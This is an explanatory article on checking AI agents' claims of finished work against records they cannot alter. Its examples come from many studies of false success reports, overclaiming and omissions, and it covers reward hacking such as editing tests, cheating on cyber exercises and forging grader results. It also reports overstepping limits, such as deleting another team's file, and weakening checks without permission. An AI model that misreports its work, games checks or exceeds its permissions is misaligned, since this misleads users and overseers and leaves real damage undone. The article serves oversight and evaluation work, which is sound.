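# Checking an AI agent's completion claims against evidence it cannot alter

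## What a completion claim says, and what would make it true

An AI agent is a language model that can act on other systems through tools, such as a command shell, a code repository, a database or a cloud account. The model reads a request and outputs a tool call, then ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model writes a final message instead of another tool call, or until the loop reaches a limit on time or cost. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other government cyber security agencies, also lists external data sources, memory and planning workflows as parts of an agent.

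How much an agent can change depends on its permissions, the rights attached to the accounts and keys it uses. Read access to a payment database lets it look up a refund, and write access lets it create or delete one. Administrator rights cover nearly everything in a system, often including its logs and the rights of other accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners tell organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology goes further, telling deployers not to give agents administrator privileges at all, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026). Huawei Cloud warns its customers against granting permissions with a single click to save time, presumably because broad access is convenient.

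An agent's run leaves a transcript, which records its messages, tool calls and tool results in order. The transcript usually ends with a final report, which may be all that anyone reads. Developers now often hand over a task and come back to the report without following the steps in between, as Yang, He and colleagues note in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026). The outcome, meaning what happened in the world, is separate from both texts. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked". The outcome there is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

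### Claims and acceptance conditions

A completion claim is an agent's statement that it has done a task, or a stated part of one. Yang and colleagues define a report as the agent's complete account of its work at one point in a conversation, and a claim as a checkable statement within that report, so the same report can contain a true claim about the tests and a false one about the delivery.

Checking a completion claim requires an acceptance condition, which is a test on the state of the world that is true exactly when the task counts as done. *τ-bench* (2024), a set of simulated customer-service tasks, introduced an early version for agents. Each task is designed so that company policy and the customer's wishes allow only one final state of the database, so comparing databases can replace human judges. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses the same method and counts a task as solved if the world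 ends up equivalent to the target state. Because the test checks only the final state, many different sequences of actions may pass.

Most real tasks have several requirements. *Davinci-Tool* (2026), a method for building training tasks for agents, splits a task into small conditions that a computer can evaluate as true or false, and multiplies the results. In simplified form, for a final state *s* and conditions *v*₁ to *v*ⱼ, each worth 1 if it holds and 0 if it does not:

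*accepted*(*s*) = *v*₁(*s*) × *v*₂(*s*) × … × *v*ⱼ(*s*)

A single zero makes the product zero, so a task with one missing part is not done. The method also checks the target conditions before the agent starts. If one already holds, the designers revise the task, because an agent could otherwise pass by doing nothing.

Success on some tasks depends on whether an event happened rather than on the final state. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that control a simulated robot. In 21 of its 25 tasks, success depends on the final physical state, and in the other four it depends on whether something happened along the way. Someone can check whether such an event happened only if a record of it survives.

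Writing down the condition also reveals disagreements that were hidden in the original request. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026), in *Done Is Not Correct*, had agents design mechanical parts and mapped every stated requirement to an exact measurement. A mechanical engineer then judged 81 of the parts without seeing the automatic verdicts, and disagreed with 14 of those verdicts. Ten of the 14 concerned one L-shaped bracket, because the wording allowed a base either 40 or 48 millimetres deep. An agent's report that this bracket was done could be right on one reading and wrong on the other, even if everyone was honest and every measurement was correct. The person who sets a task should therefore settle the acceptance condition before reading the report, because afterwards it is too easy to pick the reading that fits.

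### The four cases

Once the condition is fixed, the claim and the state can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Acceptance condition holds | Acceptance condition does not hold |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reports "done"** | true success | false success |
| **Agent reports "not done"** | underclaim | honest failure |

False success does the most damage. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that told a customer it had processed a $686 refund when the database contained no such refund. The customer stops asking, and nobody looks into it. An honest failure, which for Advani includes handing the customer to a human, leaves the same work undone, but somebody knows to do it. Underclaims waste effort, and a person who believes one may repeat a payment that already went through.

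All four combinations of claim and outcome occur in practice. Lyu and colleagues compared each agent's verdict on its own work with that of a hidden checker, whose result the agent never saw. The strongest system they tested, GPT-6 Astra, completed 55 of 75 attempts, correctly reporting success on 54 and underclaiming on one. Of its 20 failures, it reported 14 honestly and claimed success on three. It made no claim about the other three because it hit a limit before it could report. A missing claim fits none of the four categories, so counting it as either honest or mistaken makes the tally misleading.

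A claim of success that doesn't match the actual state is a "false success" whether or not the agent meant to deceive. The agent may have misread a tool's output or checked the wrong copy of a file. How common these mismatches are depends heavily on the setting. *AutoformBench* (2026) found ten false claims of success in 2,969 reports on formal mathematics, while Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim of some kind in 37% of 435 reports on ordinary software work.

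### Action, state and purpose

"Done" can mean that the agent took an action, that a certain state now holds, or that the work served its purpose. People switch between these meanings without noticing, and agents' reports also mix them.

An agent can take an action without bringing about the state that the action was meant to produce. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues examined, a developer wanted a fix included in a particular pull request (proposed changes that maintainers review and then merge into the main code). The agent wrote the fix, uploaded it to the right branch and reported that it was "already on that PR". But the pull request had been merged more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code did not contain it. Lyu and colleagues also recorded robot tasks that failed even though the arm had completed its commanded motions.

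An agent can also take the action and reach the state that the automatic check requires without achieving the task's purpose. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 changes written by agents. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the automatic tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code. The estimate allows for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after criticism, so the figure is a poor guide to what current agents can do. But the results do show that claiming the tests pass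 is different from claiming the project can use the change.

An agent can also fail a check while serving the purpose behind it. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking test as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. An acceptance condition never matches its purpose exactly. When an agent satisfies the condition without doing the work it is meant to check, researchers call it reward hacking.

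A good state also does not prove that the agent took the actions it reports. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review collections of files and compared the reports with the transcripts. They count it as an overclaim when an agent reports work that its transcript shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened, whether or not the finished review is correct. Lyu and colleagues use "overclaim" for a claim of success on a failed task, which is a claim about the state, so figures from the two works measure different things. Smyth and colleagues also distinguish agents that admit they skipped some files from agents that do not mention it, which misleads the reader even though they have made no false statement.

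Each kind of assertion needs its own kind of evidence. Checking whether an agent took an action requires a record of actions, such as a transcript or log. Checking a state can be done by querying the system that holds it. Claims about purpose are harder to check because the evidence often arrives later and may require human judgement.

### A payment bug, 1,200 refunds and 12 machines

Suppose an online shop's payment software, which charges customers through an outside payment processor, has a bug that charged 1,200 customers twice. The shop gives an agent administrator rights over its code repository, its account with the processor and its cloud account. It asks the agent to fix the bug and merge the fix into the main code, refund the 1,200 extra charges, and shut down 12 unused virtual machines (computers simulated in software) that the shop rents from a cloud provider. A few hours later,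 the agent reports that the fix is merged, the tests pass, 1,200 refunds have been issued and the 12 machines are off.

The report contains four claims, and none of them mentions a purpose. The shop's owner will read the purposes in anyway.

| Claim | State that would make it true | Purpose behind it | Records that could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix merged | The main code contains the fix | Customers pay once | The repository's history; later, the processor's list of new charges |
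| Tests pass | The test suite, run on the merged code, ends without a failure | The service works and nothing else has broken | The result of a test run on that exact version; later, error reports from the live service |
| 1,200 refunds issued | Each extra charge has one successful refund | Customers have their money back | The processor's refund records; customers' bank statements |
| 12 machines off | The 12 named machines have stopped | The shop no longer pays for machines it does not need | The cloud provider's list of machines; usage figures and the bill |

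Merging does nothing for customers until the shop also deploys the new code (puts it into the running service). Yang and colleagues found a production system reported as "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version. The shop would therefore want to know which version is live as well as which is in the repository.

"Tests pass" does not specify which tests were run, on which version, or against what. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, a software plugin passed a start-up test in 19 milliseconds, but the test used an imitation of the program the plugin was meant to connect to. The agent gave assurances that the plugin would start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it for real.

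Requesting a refund is an action, and the state the shop wants, a successful refund, may not follow for weeks. Stripe, a large payment processor, gives each refund a status, and its *The Refund object* lists these as pending, requiring action, succeeded, failed or cancelled. Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses* gives two reasons why a refund may stay pending: the customer's bank is still processing it, or the merchant's account holds too little money. If each refund is $40 and the shop's account holds $36,000, the agent can request all 1,200 refunds, but the balance covers only 900 and the other 300 wait. The claim "1,200 refunds issued" is then true only of the requests. A refund can also fail after it is created, for example if the customer's card has expired, and the return of the money can take up to 30 days, according to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*. The acceptance condition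 therefore needs a date. It also needs to match refunds to charges one by one, since a total of 1,200 could include ten customers who received two refunds and ten who received none.

The claim about the machines is the simplest of the four, but its truth still depends on how many were running at the start. If three of the 12 were already off that morning, "12 machines off" is true but "I shut down 12 machines" is false. Telling the two apart requires comparing a list from before the run with one from after it. It takes longer to find out whether the shutdown served its purpose. The saving appears in a later bill, and if one of the "unused" machines ran the month-end accounts, the shop won't find out until the end of the month.

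## False success reports: what they are and how often they occur

In the shop example, "1,200 refunds issued" is a false success if the acceptance condition requires a successful refund for every extra charge and even one is missing. It is a false success whatever the agent believed or wanted. Whether the agent invents a refund or misreads "pending" as "succeeded", a customer is left without the money, and the shop finds the error by checking the processor's records.

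Intent still matters for what the shop does next. It might fix a misreading by making the status clearer, while an invented refund is a reason to take the agent off payments. But intent is hard to establish, and a count that depended on it would partly measure how well people guess motives. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes a study for Transluce, a research organisation that investigates AI systems. In the study, an AI judge first decides whether a reasonable user would get a more favourable impression of the work than the evidence supports, whether or not the agent intended it. The judge considers signs of fabrication or knowing falsehood only afterwards, when it rates how serious the case is.

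### Omissions and lucky claims

A report can leave out something important without containing a false sentence. For *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded agents working on 37 software issues and generated 4,799 questions about the state of the work, such as which attempts had failed and what risks remained. An AI reader scored 92.7% with the full record, but 52.0% with only the user's instructions and the agent's reports. Even on the 30 issues that hidden tests confirmed were fixed, the final gap between the two scores was 34.8 percentage points. In one case, the agent had noticed that changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices with certain custom account types, but its progress reports didn't convey this.

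An omission makes a report a false success when the agent presents the whole task as done when part of it isn't. A true report of a working fix is not a false success, however much it leaves out. Many of the omitted details are ones no supervisor would need, although the gap was about the same (36.1 points) for questions that two AI models both judged relevant to supervision.

An agent can also make a claim without good grounds and turn out to be right. Zhang describes an agent that added a link to a website's dashboard and listed the link under "Verified working". The dashboard was behind a login page the agent could not get past, so it had never seen the link. The link may well have been there, in which case the claim was true and there was no false success. Zhang still counts this as "overselling" because the agent claimed a check it had not made. Yang and colleagues also count claims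 that go further than the records support, but note that a lack of support doesn't make a claim false.

The shop would want to know about claims that are true only by luck, since "the tests pass" gives little assurance when the agent never ran them, even if they would have passed. But counting these claims makes the reported rate higher than the rate of false success.

### Tasks with a known right answer

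Simulated tasks give the cleanest counts, because a program can compare the final database with the correct one. Advani collected 9,876 agent runs on tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The agents were built on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and failed in 1,730 runs. Advani sorted these failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" or "I cannot", which gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. In a sample of 200 unambiguous cases, human labels matched the automatic ones 91.5% of the time.

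The results differed greatly between the three kinds of customer service. The last column below follows from the other three.

| Domain | Runs | Failures | False successes, share of failures | False successes, share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the state of the system. In telecom, the simulated customer can change it too, and can check whether the agent's fix worked. This may lead agents to report more honestly, but Advani offers that only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain of this type, had only 15 false successes, and differs from the others in other ways. For instance, troubleshooting calls may be more likely to end with a transfer to a human, which Advani counts as an honest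 failure.

The choice of model mattered a great deal as well. GPT-5.2 reported success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview in 79%.

Advani's highest overall figure, 75.8%, is now mainly of historical interest because it comes from older models such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3. They were tested on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps. The figure is a percentage of the 1,879 failed runs in which the agent recorded a verdict on its own work. Advani excluded two further agent designs because they recorded "success" every time they finished, regardless of the outcome.

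Smyth and colleagues tested much newer models on long, tedious but feasible work. The agents had to review a set of files, such as a software team's backlog, a collection of mathematical proofs or the code of a payments service awaiting release. Each set fitted within the amount of text the model could handle at once, so lack of room could not explain an unopened file. The agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs across 12 models, even though seeing a single line unique to a file counted as opening it.

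In 52.8% of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the unread files. Together, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews misled the reader, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Reading the files is part of a review task, so a false claim to have read them all is also a false success report.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. But the scenarios were deliberately demanding, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably lead to false claims, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to how often agents mislead people in general.

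In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, and compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own records. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on agents built from scratch and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an existing agent's score, or 15% overall. That rate looks modest given that the agents built from scratch averaged only 11.2 points out of 100 on cases the builders had not seen.

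The figure is low partly because Wang and colleagues compared the reports with the builder's own records. In 11 of the runs, the builder finished with at least 90 points on the sample cases it could see, but the resulting agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. Such a builder could report success without contradicting its records, and the customer would still receive an agent that doesn't work. Checking reports against those records therefore misses some false successes.

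The agent claimed completion in all nine reports that the records contradicted, and the records contradicted none of the reports in which it admitted partial failure. Nine is a small number, but the pattern makes sense because an agent that admits partial failure is claiming less. Someone with time to check only a few reports should probably start with those in which the agent claims unqualified success.

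### Reports from real development work

Two studies draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between software developers and coding agents. In one, Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, meaning a false or unsupported one. A hundred of those contained two or more. The developers in SWE-chat chose to publish their logs and worked on public projects, so the rate may be different for company software. Yang and colleagues don't present the figure as an estimate even for the whole collection.

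To find out what unfaithful claims look like, they took a separate set of 339 claims that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted were wrong or unsupported, and sorted them into four categories and 11 subtypes. Some claims belong to more than one, so the shares total more than 100%.

| Category | Claims | Subtypes, with number of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 235 (69.3%) | Unfinished work (110); conditions the work does not handle (71); an intermediate result treated as proof that something works (56) | An agent reported "Done" after uploading its changes to the wrong branch |
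| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | Wrong result of a check (21); wrong account of an action (13); wrong quantity (11) | An agent added four to-do files to an existing six and reported a total of 14 |
| Faulty explanations | 42 (12.4%) | Unsupported cause (25); incorrect technical rule (17) | An agent blamed silent audio on one component without ruling out the others |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | Wrong object (13); wrong version or state (12); wrong source (3) | An agent edited a list on a settings page and reported the change as made to a different part of the interface |

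Many of these reports accompanied real work. The agent that wrongly reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, and only the delivery was missing. Another agent raised the default number of search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings, but the page still requested 100 at a time, so the new default had no effect. In cases like these, a reviewer who sees genuine edits and passing tests still knows very little about whether the final claim is true.

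The proportions in the table probably overrepresent errors that are easy to notice. A user can see that a button is missing, but might never find out that the agent named the wrong cause for a bug. Not every unfaithful claim is a false success. An agent can fix a bug, report the fix truthfully and still be wrong about why the bug occurred.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three turns and 5.6 minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. The recorded minutes exclude the time between the agent's answer and the user's next message, when the developer may be reading or testing, so the total time is longer. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other SWE-chat sessions.

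These are also the cases that somebody caught. *Agents of Chaos* describes agents that reported deleting confidential information when the underlying data was still accessible. Anyone who believed such a report would have no reason to check whether the data was gone.

Zhang's study covers about 8,600 sessions from SWE-chat and Transluce's own use of coding agents. The AI judge looked for overselling and for "monitor evasion", or weakening a test or review without the user's permission. It rated a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or the consequences were serious, such as an unreviewed change going into a live service. In one severe case, a broken tool for asking the user questions returned 16 empty answers. The agent invented a decision for each question and saved these decisions as the user's choices.

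Zhang summarises the result as severe cases of each behaviour in around 2% of sessions, but this is the rate in SWE-chat alone (1.8% for overselling and 1.9% for monitor evasion). In Transluce's own sessions the rates were 0.1% and zero, so pooling the two sources gives about 1% for severe overselling. In Zhang's full results, overselling of any severity appeared in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's. This sixfold difference could come from the users, the tasks or the models, and the data do not separate them. The rates also depend on the judge. Advani found that AI judges often miss false successes, although a purpose-built detector by Yang and colleagues did much better on different data.

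### How 2%, 37% and 80% can all be right

The main figures count different things and divide by different totals:

| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Severe overselling | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 1.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | A report that the agent's own records contradict | 61 final reports | 15% |
| Zhang | Overselling of any severity | 4,788 SWE-chat sessions | 34.7% |
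| Advani | A claim of success on a failed task | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
| Yang and colleagues | At least one false or unsupported claim | 435 SWE-chat reports | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim of a complete review, or silence about the gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |

The 2% and 37% figures come from the same collection of conversations. Zhang's broad count of 34.7% is close to the 37% found by Yang and colleagues, and the 2% figure includes only the cases from Zhang's count that the judge rated severe. The 80% figure excludes every run in which the agent opened all the files. Of all 1,140 runs, 54.6% misled the reader, on tasks chosen to be tedious.

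None of these rates directly answers the question that the shop's owner has after reading "done", which is how likely the report is to be wrong. Let *f* be the share of tasks that the agent fails, *q* the share of those failures that it reports as successes, and *s* the share of its successes that it reports as such. Then:

share of "done" reports that are false = *f* × *q* / (*f* × *q* + (1 − *f*) × *s*)

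In Advani's customer-service runs, *f* is 17.5% and *q* is 35.6%. If the agents reported every real success (*s* = 1), about 7% of their "done" reports were false. The rate was similar for a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, in the robot test by Lyu and colleagues. Three of its 57 claims of success, or about 5%, were false.

An agent can therefore misreport a third of its failures and still be right 93% of the time when it reports success, because it rarely fails. If harder work raised its failure rate to 50% and it misreported the same share of its failures, about 26% of its success reports would be false. A team that has learned to trust an agent on small jobs should expect more false reports when it starts assigning difficult ones.

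### The agent that logged itself out

Some false successes are hard to spot because almost every step looks sensible. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *An agent's account of its own work is not evidence of what…*, describes a browser agent, running on Llama-3.3-70B, that had to log in to a practice website. Success meant that the page showed a "Logout" link when the agent stopped. The agent typed a username and password, clicked the login button, and correctly concluded from the "Logout" link that the login had worked. Then it clicked the link, which logged it out. Its final report was "Login link is present, indicating a successful login."

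No tool had returned an error, and the page did have a "Login" link, but the agent drew the wrong conclusion from it. The acceptance condition had held for a moment, so a log of events would contain a genuine login. Checking the final page reveals that the agent undid its own work.

The agent failed this way in 34 of 89 runs (38%), and the rate in individual sessions ranged from 10% to 60% with the same code. When the author added three dummy links that pushed "Logout" further down the list, there were no such failures in 26 runs. The author thinks the agent still failed to detect when it had finished, and that the failures stopped only because "Logout" was no longer in the position where the agent tended to click.

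In a separate set of 160 runs, the author gave four tasks to two other models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b. Both completed the login task correctly every time. On the other three tasks, 91 of 120 runs ended in false success. No agent reported failure in any of the 160 runs. Compared with Mistral Small, gpt-oss-120b falsely reported success slightly more often on a counting task (20 of 20 runs, against 18) and much less often on a deletion task (two, against 12).

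The agents could report failure, though. When the author cut off the login session halfway through, which brought back the login page, Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs.

The author acknowledges weaknesses in this evidence. One person built the test, ran it and checked the results, finding five measurement errors in the process. Nobody else has repeated it. Groq, which ran the Llama model for the experiment, has since withdrawn the model, so the log-out result can't be reproduced on the same service. The experiment covered so few tasks and models that it is better evidence that this kind of failure exists than of how common it is.

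### Why agents report success falsely

One explanation is that agents don't check their work. Advani read the reasoning of Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview and found that it argued an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had. The 56 claims in which agents treated an intermediate result as proof also fit this explanation. But a failure to check can't explain much of what Smyth and colleagues observed. An agent's context already shows whether it has opened a file, so it needs no further check to avoid claiming a complete review. Within both the Claude and GPT families, stronger models misled about as often as weaker ones when a review was incomplete.

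Smyth and colleagues suspect that training causes the false reports, and they suggest two ways this could happen, though they tested neither. Graders may be unable to tell a convincing summary from finished work, in which case training rewards the summary. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from reporting it done, and agents would make false reports only when the work became long and dull.

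Some evidence suggests that graders are at fault. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody has measured the same models without this training, so the figure doesn't show whether it helped. Learning to admit that a task is impossible may not teach a model to admit that it stopped halfway through a possible one.

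Task difficulty seems to matter, but the evidence conflicts on how. Smyth and colleagues cite a finding by METR that models cheat more on the hardest tasks, which makes sense if harder tasks take more effort to do but no more effort to claim as done. In Advani's older AppWorld data, however, agents claimed success in 88% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70% of those on the hardest.

More of the results fit a simpler pattern, in which agents tend to report a failure when something in front of them makes it obvious. The login page that reappeared made the failure obvious, and a telecom customer whose phone still doesn't work might do the same, but an unread file produces no error message. This is a conjecture drawn from quite different experiments, but it is easy to test, for example by showing an agent a list of the files it hasn't opened just before it writes its report.

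An agent that delegates parts of a task may also make false claims by passing on its helpers' reports unchecked. In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited helper agents. Requiring them increased the share of reviews in which the agents opened every file. But when a delegated review was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

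AI companies acknowledge the problem in their system cards, which describe a new model's tests and known risks. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its card for Claude Opus 5, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". They also note that Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models on "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding work. These cards predate GPT-6 Astra, which reported 14 of its 20 failures honestly in the robot test. That is a better record than most of the models above, but the tasks differ too much to show whether the newer model is more honest or the failures were just easier to see.

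## Reward hacking, and graders that run apart from the work

Reward hacking means passing a check without doing the work the check is meant to verify. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks, receives automatic scores, and is trained to repeat whatever scored well, including shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that developers began to encounter reward hacking as they trained models on complex tasks such as software development. Agents can also take shortcuts after training, because automatic tests often determine whether their work counts as done.

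Terminal-Bench is a collection of tasks that agents carry out through a command shell. One task is to repair a security flaw in a software library. In *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026), Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues report that the task's original grader accepted a submission that deleted the vulnerable file instead of fixing it.

### The check, the work and the route

In the shop example, suppose one test places an order and counts the charges. If the agent reports "all tests pass" while this test still fails, that is a false success, and anyone who runs the tests will find out. If the agent edits the test so that two charges count as correct, that is reward hacking. The tests now pass, so running them again won't reveal that the shop still charges customers twice.

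The agent might also fix the bug properly but break a rule in the process, such as the shop's requirement that a person review every change to payment code. Cao and colleagues (2026) call it "corrupt success" when an agent reaches the right end state by breaking a rule. Customers pay once, so a check of the final state would pass.

| | Check on the final state | Work | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
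| **False success** | Fails | Not done | Running the check |
| **Reward hacking** | Passes | Not done | A better check, or one the agent cannot influence |
| **Corrupt success** | Passes | Done, by a forbidden route | A record of what the agent did |

A single run can be both reward hacking and a false success report. If the shop's acceptance condition is that each customer pays once, an agent that edits the test and reports the bug as fixed has done both. The same report would count as true if the shop had written down "the test suite passes" as its condition. This makes reward hacking harder to catch than an ordinary false report, because someone may have checked the claim and been reassured.

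An agent that cheats may not present it as cheating. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward hacking episodes include an explicit rationale in the model's written reasoning. Thaman thinks this suggests that models often frame exploits as legitimate problem-solving. MIRI adds that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while mentioning it in their reasoning.

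### Counting cheats

Reward hacking is hard to measure because a successful cheat looks like a real success. According to Houlamy and colleagues, ImpossibleBench avoids this problem by using tests that contradict the task's specification, so an agent can pass only by cheating. For instance, the specification might require a function that adds two numbers, while a test expects 2 and 3 to give 6. An honest agent follows the specification, fails the test and points out the contradiction. Some agents passed by changing the tests or altering how the program compares values.

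On impossible tasks, the cheating rate is the pass rate, so nobody has to judge what the agent was trying to do. But most real tasks have an honest solution, and a model trained on impossible ones, as some of OpenAI's have been, could do well on this test and still cut corners on ordinary work.

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds loopholes to Terminal-Bench tasks, each built so that a program can detect when an agent uses it. This avoids relying on people or AI judges to spot cheating, which can be unreliable. The program may miss agents that cheat in other ways, so its count is best read as a minimum.

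Efroni also varied how much the instructions told the agent about the loophole. This can test whether a warning deters agents only from the tricks it describes or also from others. The shop would care more about deterring the others, since it can't list every way to cheat on its tests.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating after the fact. It used programming problems from an existing collection and made it easy for an agent to cheat by writing the expected answers into its code or editing the test files. It then checked for cheating with tests the agent had not seen, AI judges, and a program that detected edits to the test files. The judges were highly effective in clear cases, and the unseen tests added very little.

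Failing a hidden test doesn't show that an agent cheated, because honest code with a bug can fail too. Hidden tests can still help someone decide whether the work is done, which is usually what the person who set the task wants to know.

### Do newer models cheat less?

An earlier paper, *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. The share of runs in which a model cheated ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for a model in DeepSeek's R1 series.

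In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity exercises, in which an agent has to find a string of characters hidden in a simulated system. The institute counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the task's scope or broke its rules, for example by searching the internet for a ready-made solution or attacking a system other than the target. All five models cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

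*最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) lists the rates by model. They ran from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. OpenAI's models did not improve steadily from version to version. GPT-5.5 cheated in 11.4% of runs, and the later GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. The institute thinks cheating depends heavily on how a developer trains a model, not only on how capable the model is.

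The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat much less on a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company. The test, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026 and covers 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times.

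| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models (anyone can download them) | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences near the top mean little. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its true rate could be close to GPT-6.2 Sol's or to the best Gemini 4 model's 8.0%. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private to keep them out of training data. It pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

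Gray Swan's idea of cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary the agent should respect, as well as fooling a score. In one example from Faisal, an agent had to free space in a shared build cache, a store of files that speeds up later software builds. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. A check on free space would have passed, so this is closer to corrupt success than to reward hacking in the narrow sense.

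The rates of 14.1% in July and 0.8% in December are not comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ. Comparisons within Gray Swan's test are better evidence of a trend. The rate fell clearly from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, and by more from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the Gemini 4 models, although part of the Gemini gap may exist because Flash models are Google's lighter ones, not because 3.8 Flash is older. The published figures for OpenAI's models show a low rate, but not how far it has fallen.

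Circumstances can also raise the rate of cheating again. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's submission.

Seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted had an even stronger effect, and 94% of the agents that saw this cheated too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. The behaviour also carried over to a new problem with an empty record of past work, where 70% of agents cheated if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen none.

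A team that tells its agent to "make the tests pass" is giving an instruction similar to Vaid's. If one agent leaves a doctored test in the repository, the next agent working there can see it. Even the best rate in the table would mean about eight cheats per 1,000 situations like Gray Swan's, so a team that runs agents all day still needs a grader that can withstand occasional attempts to cheat.

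### Why the grader's location matters

Grading most coding tasks requires running the agent's code. The agent has stopped by then, but its code can still do anything its environment allows. If the tests run in the same environment, the code can interfere with them.

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks into six classes. An agent may obtain the hidden answers, forge the test results, or alter the tests and the tools they depend on. One test may leave something behind that changes another test's result. The code may return output that breaks the program grading it, or the agent may misuse its network access.

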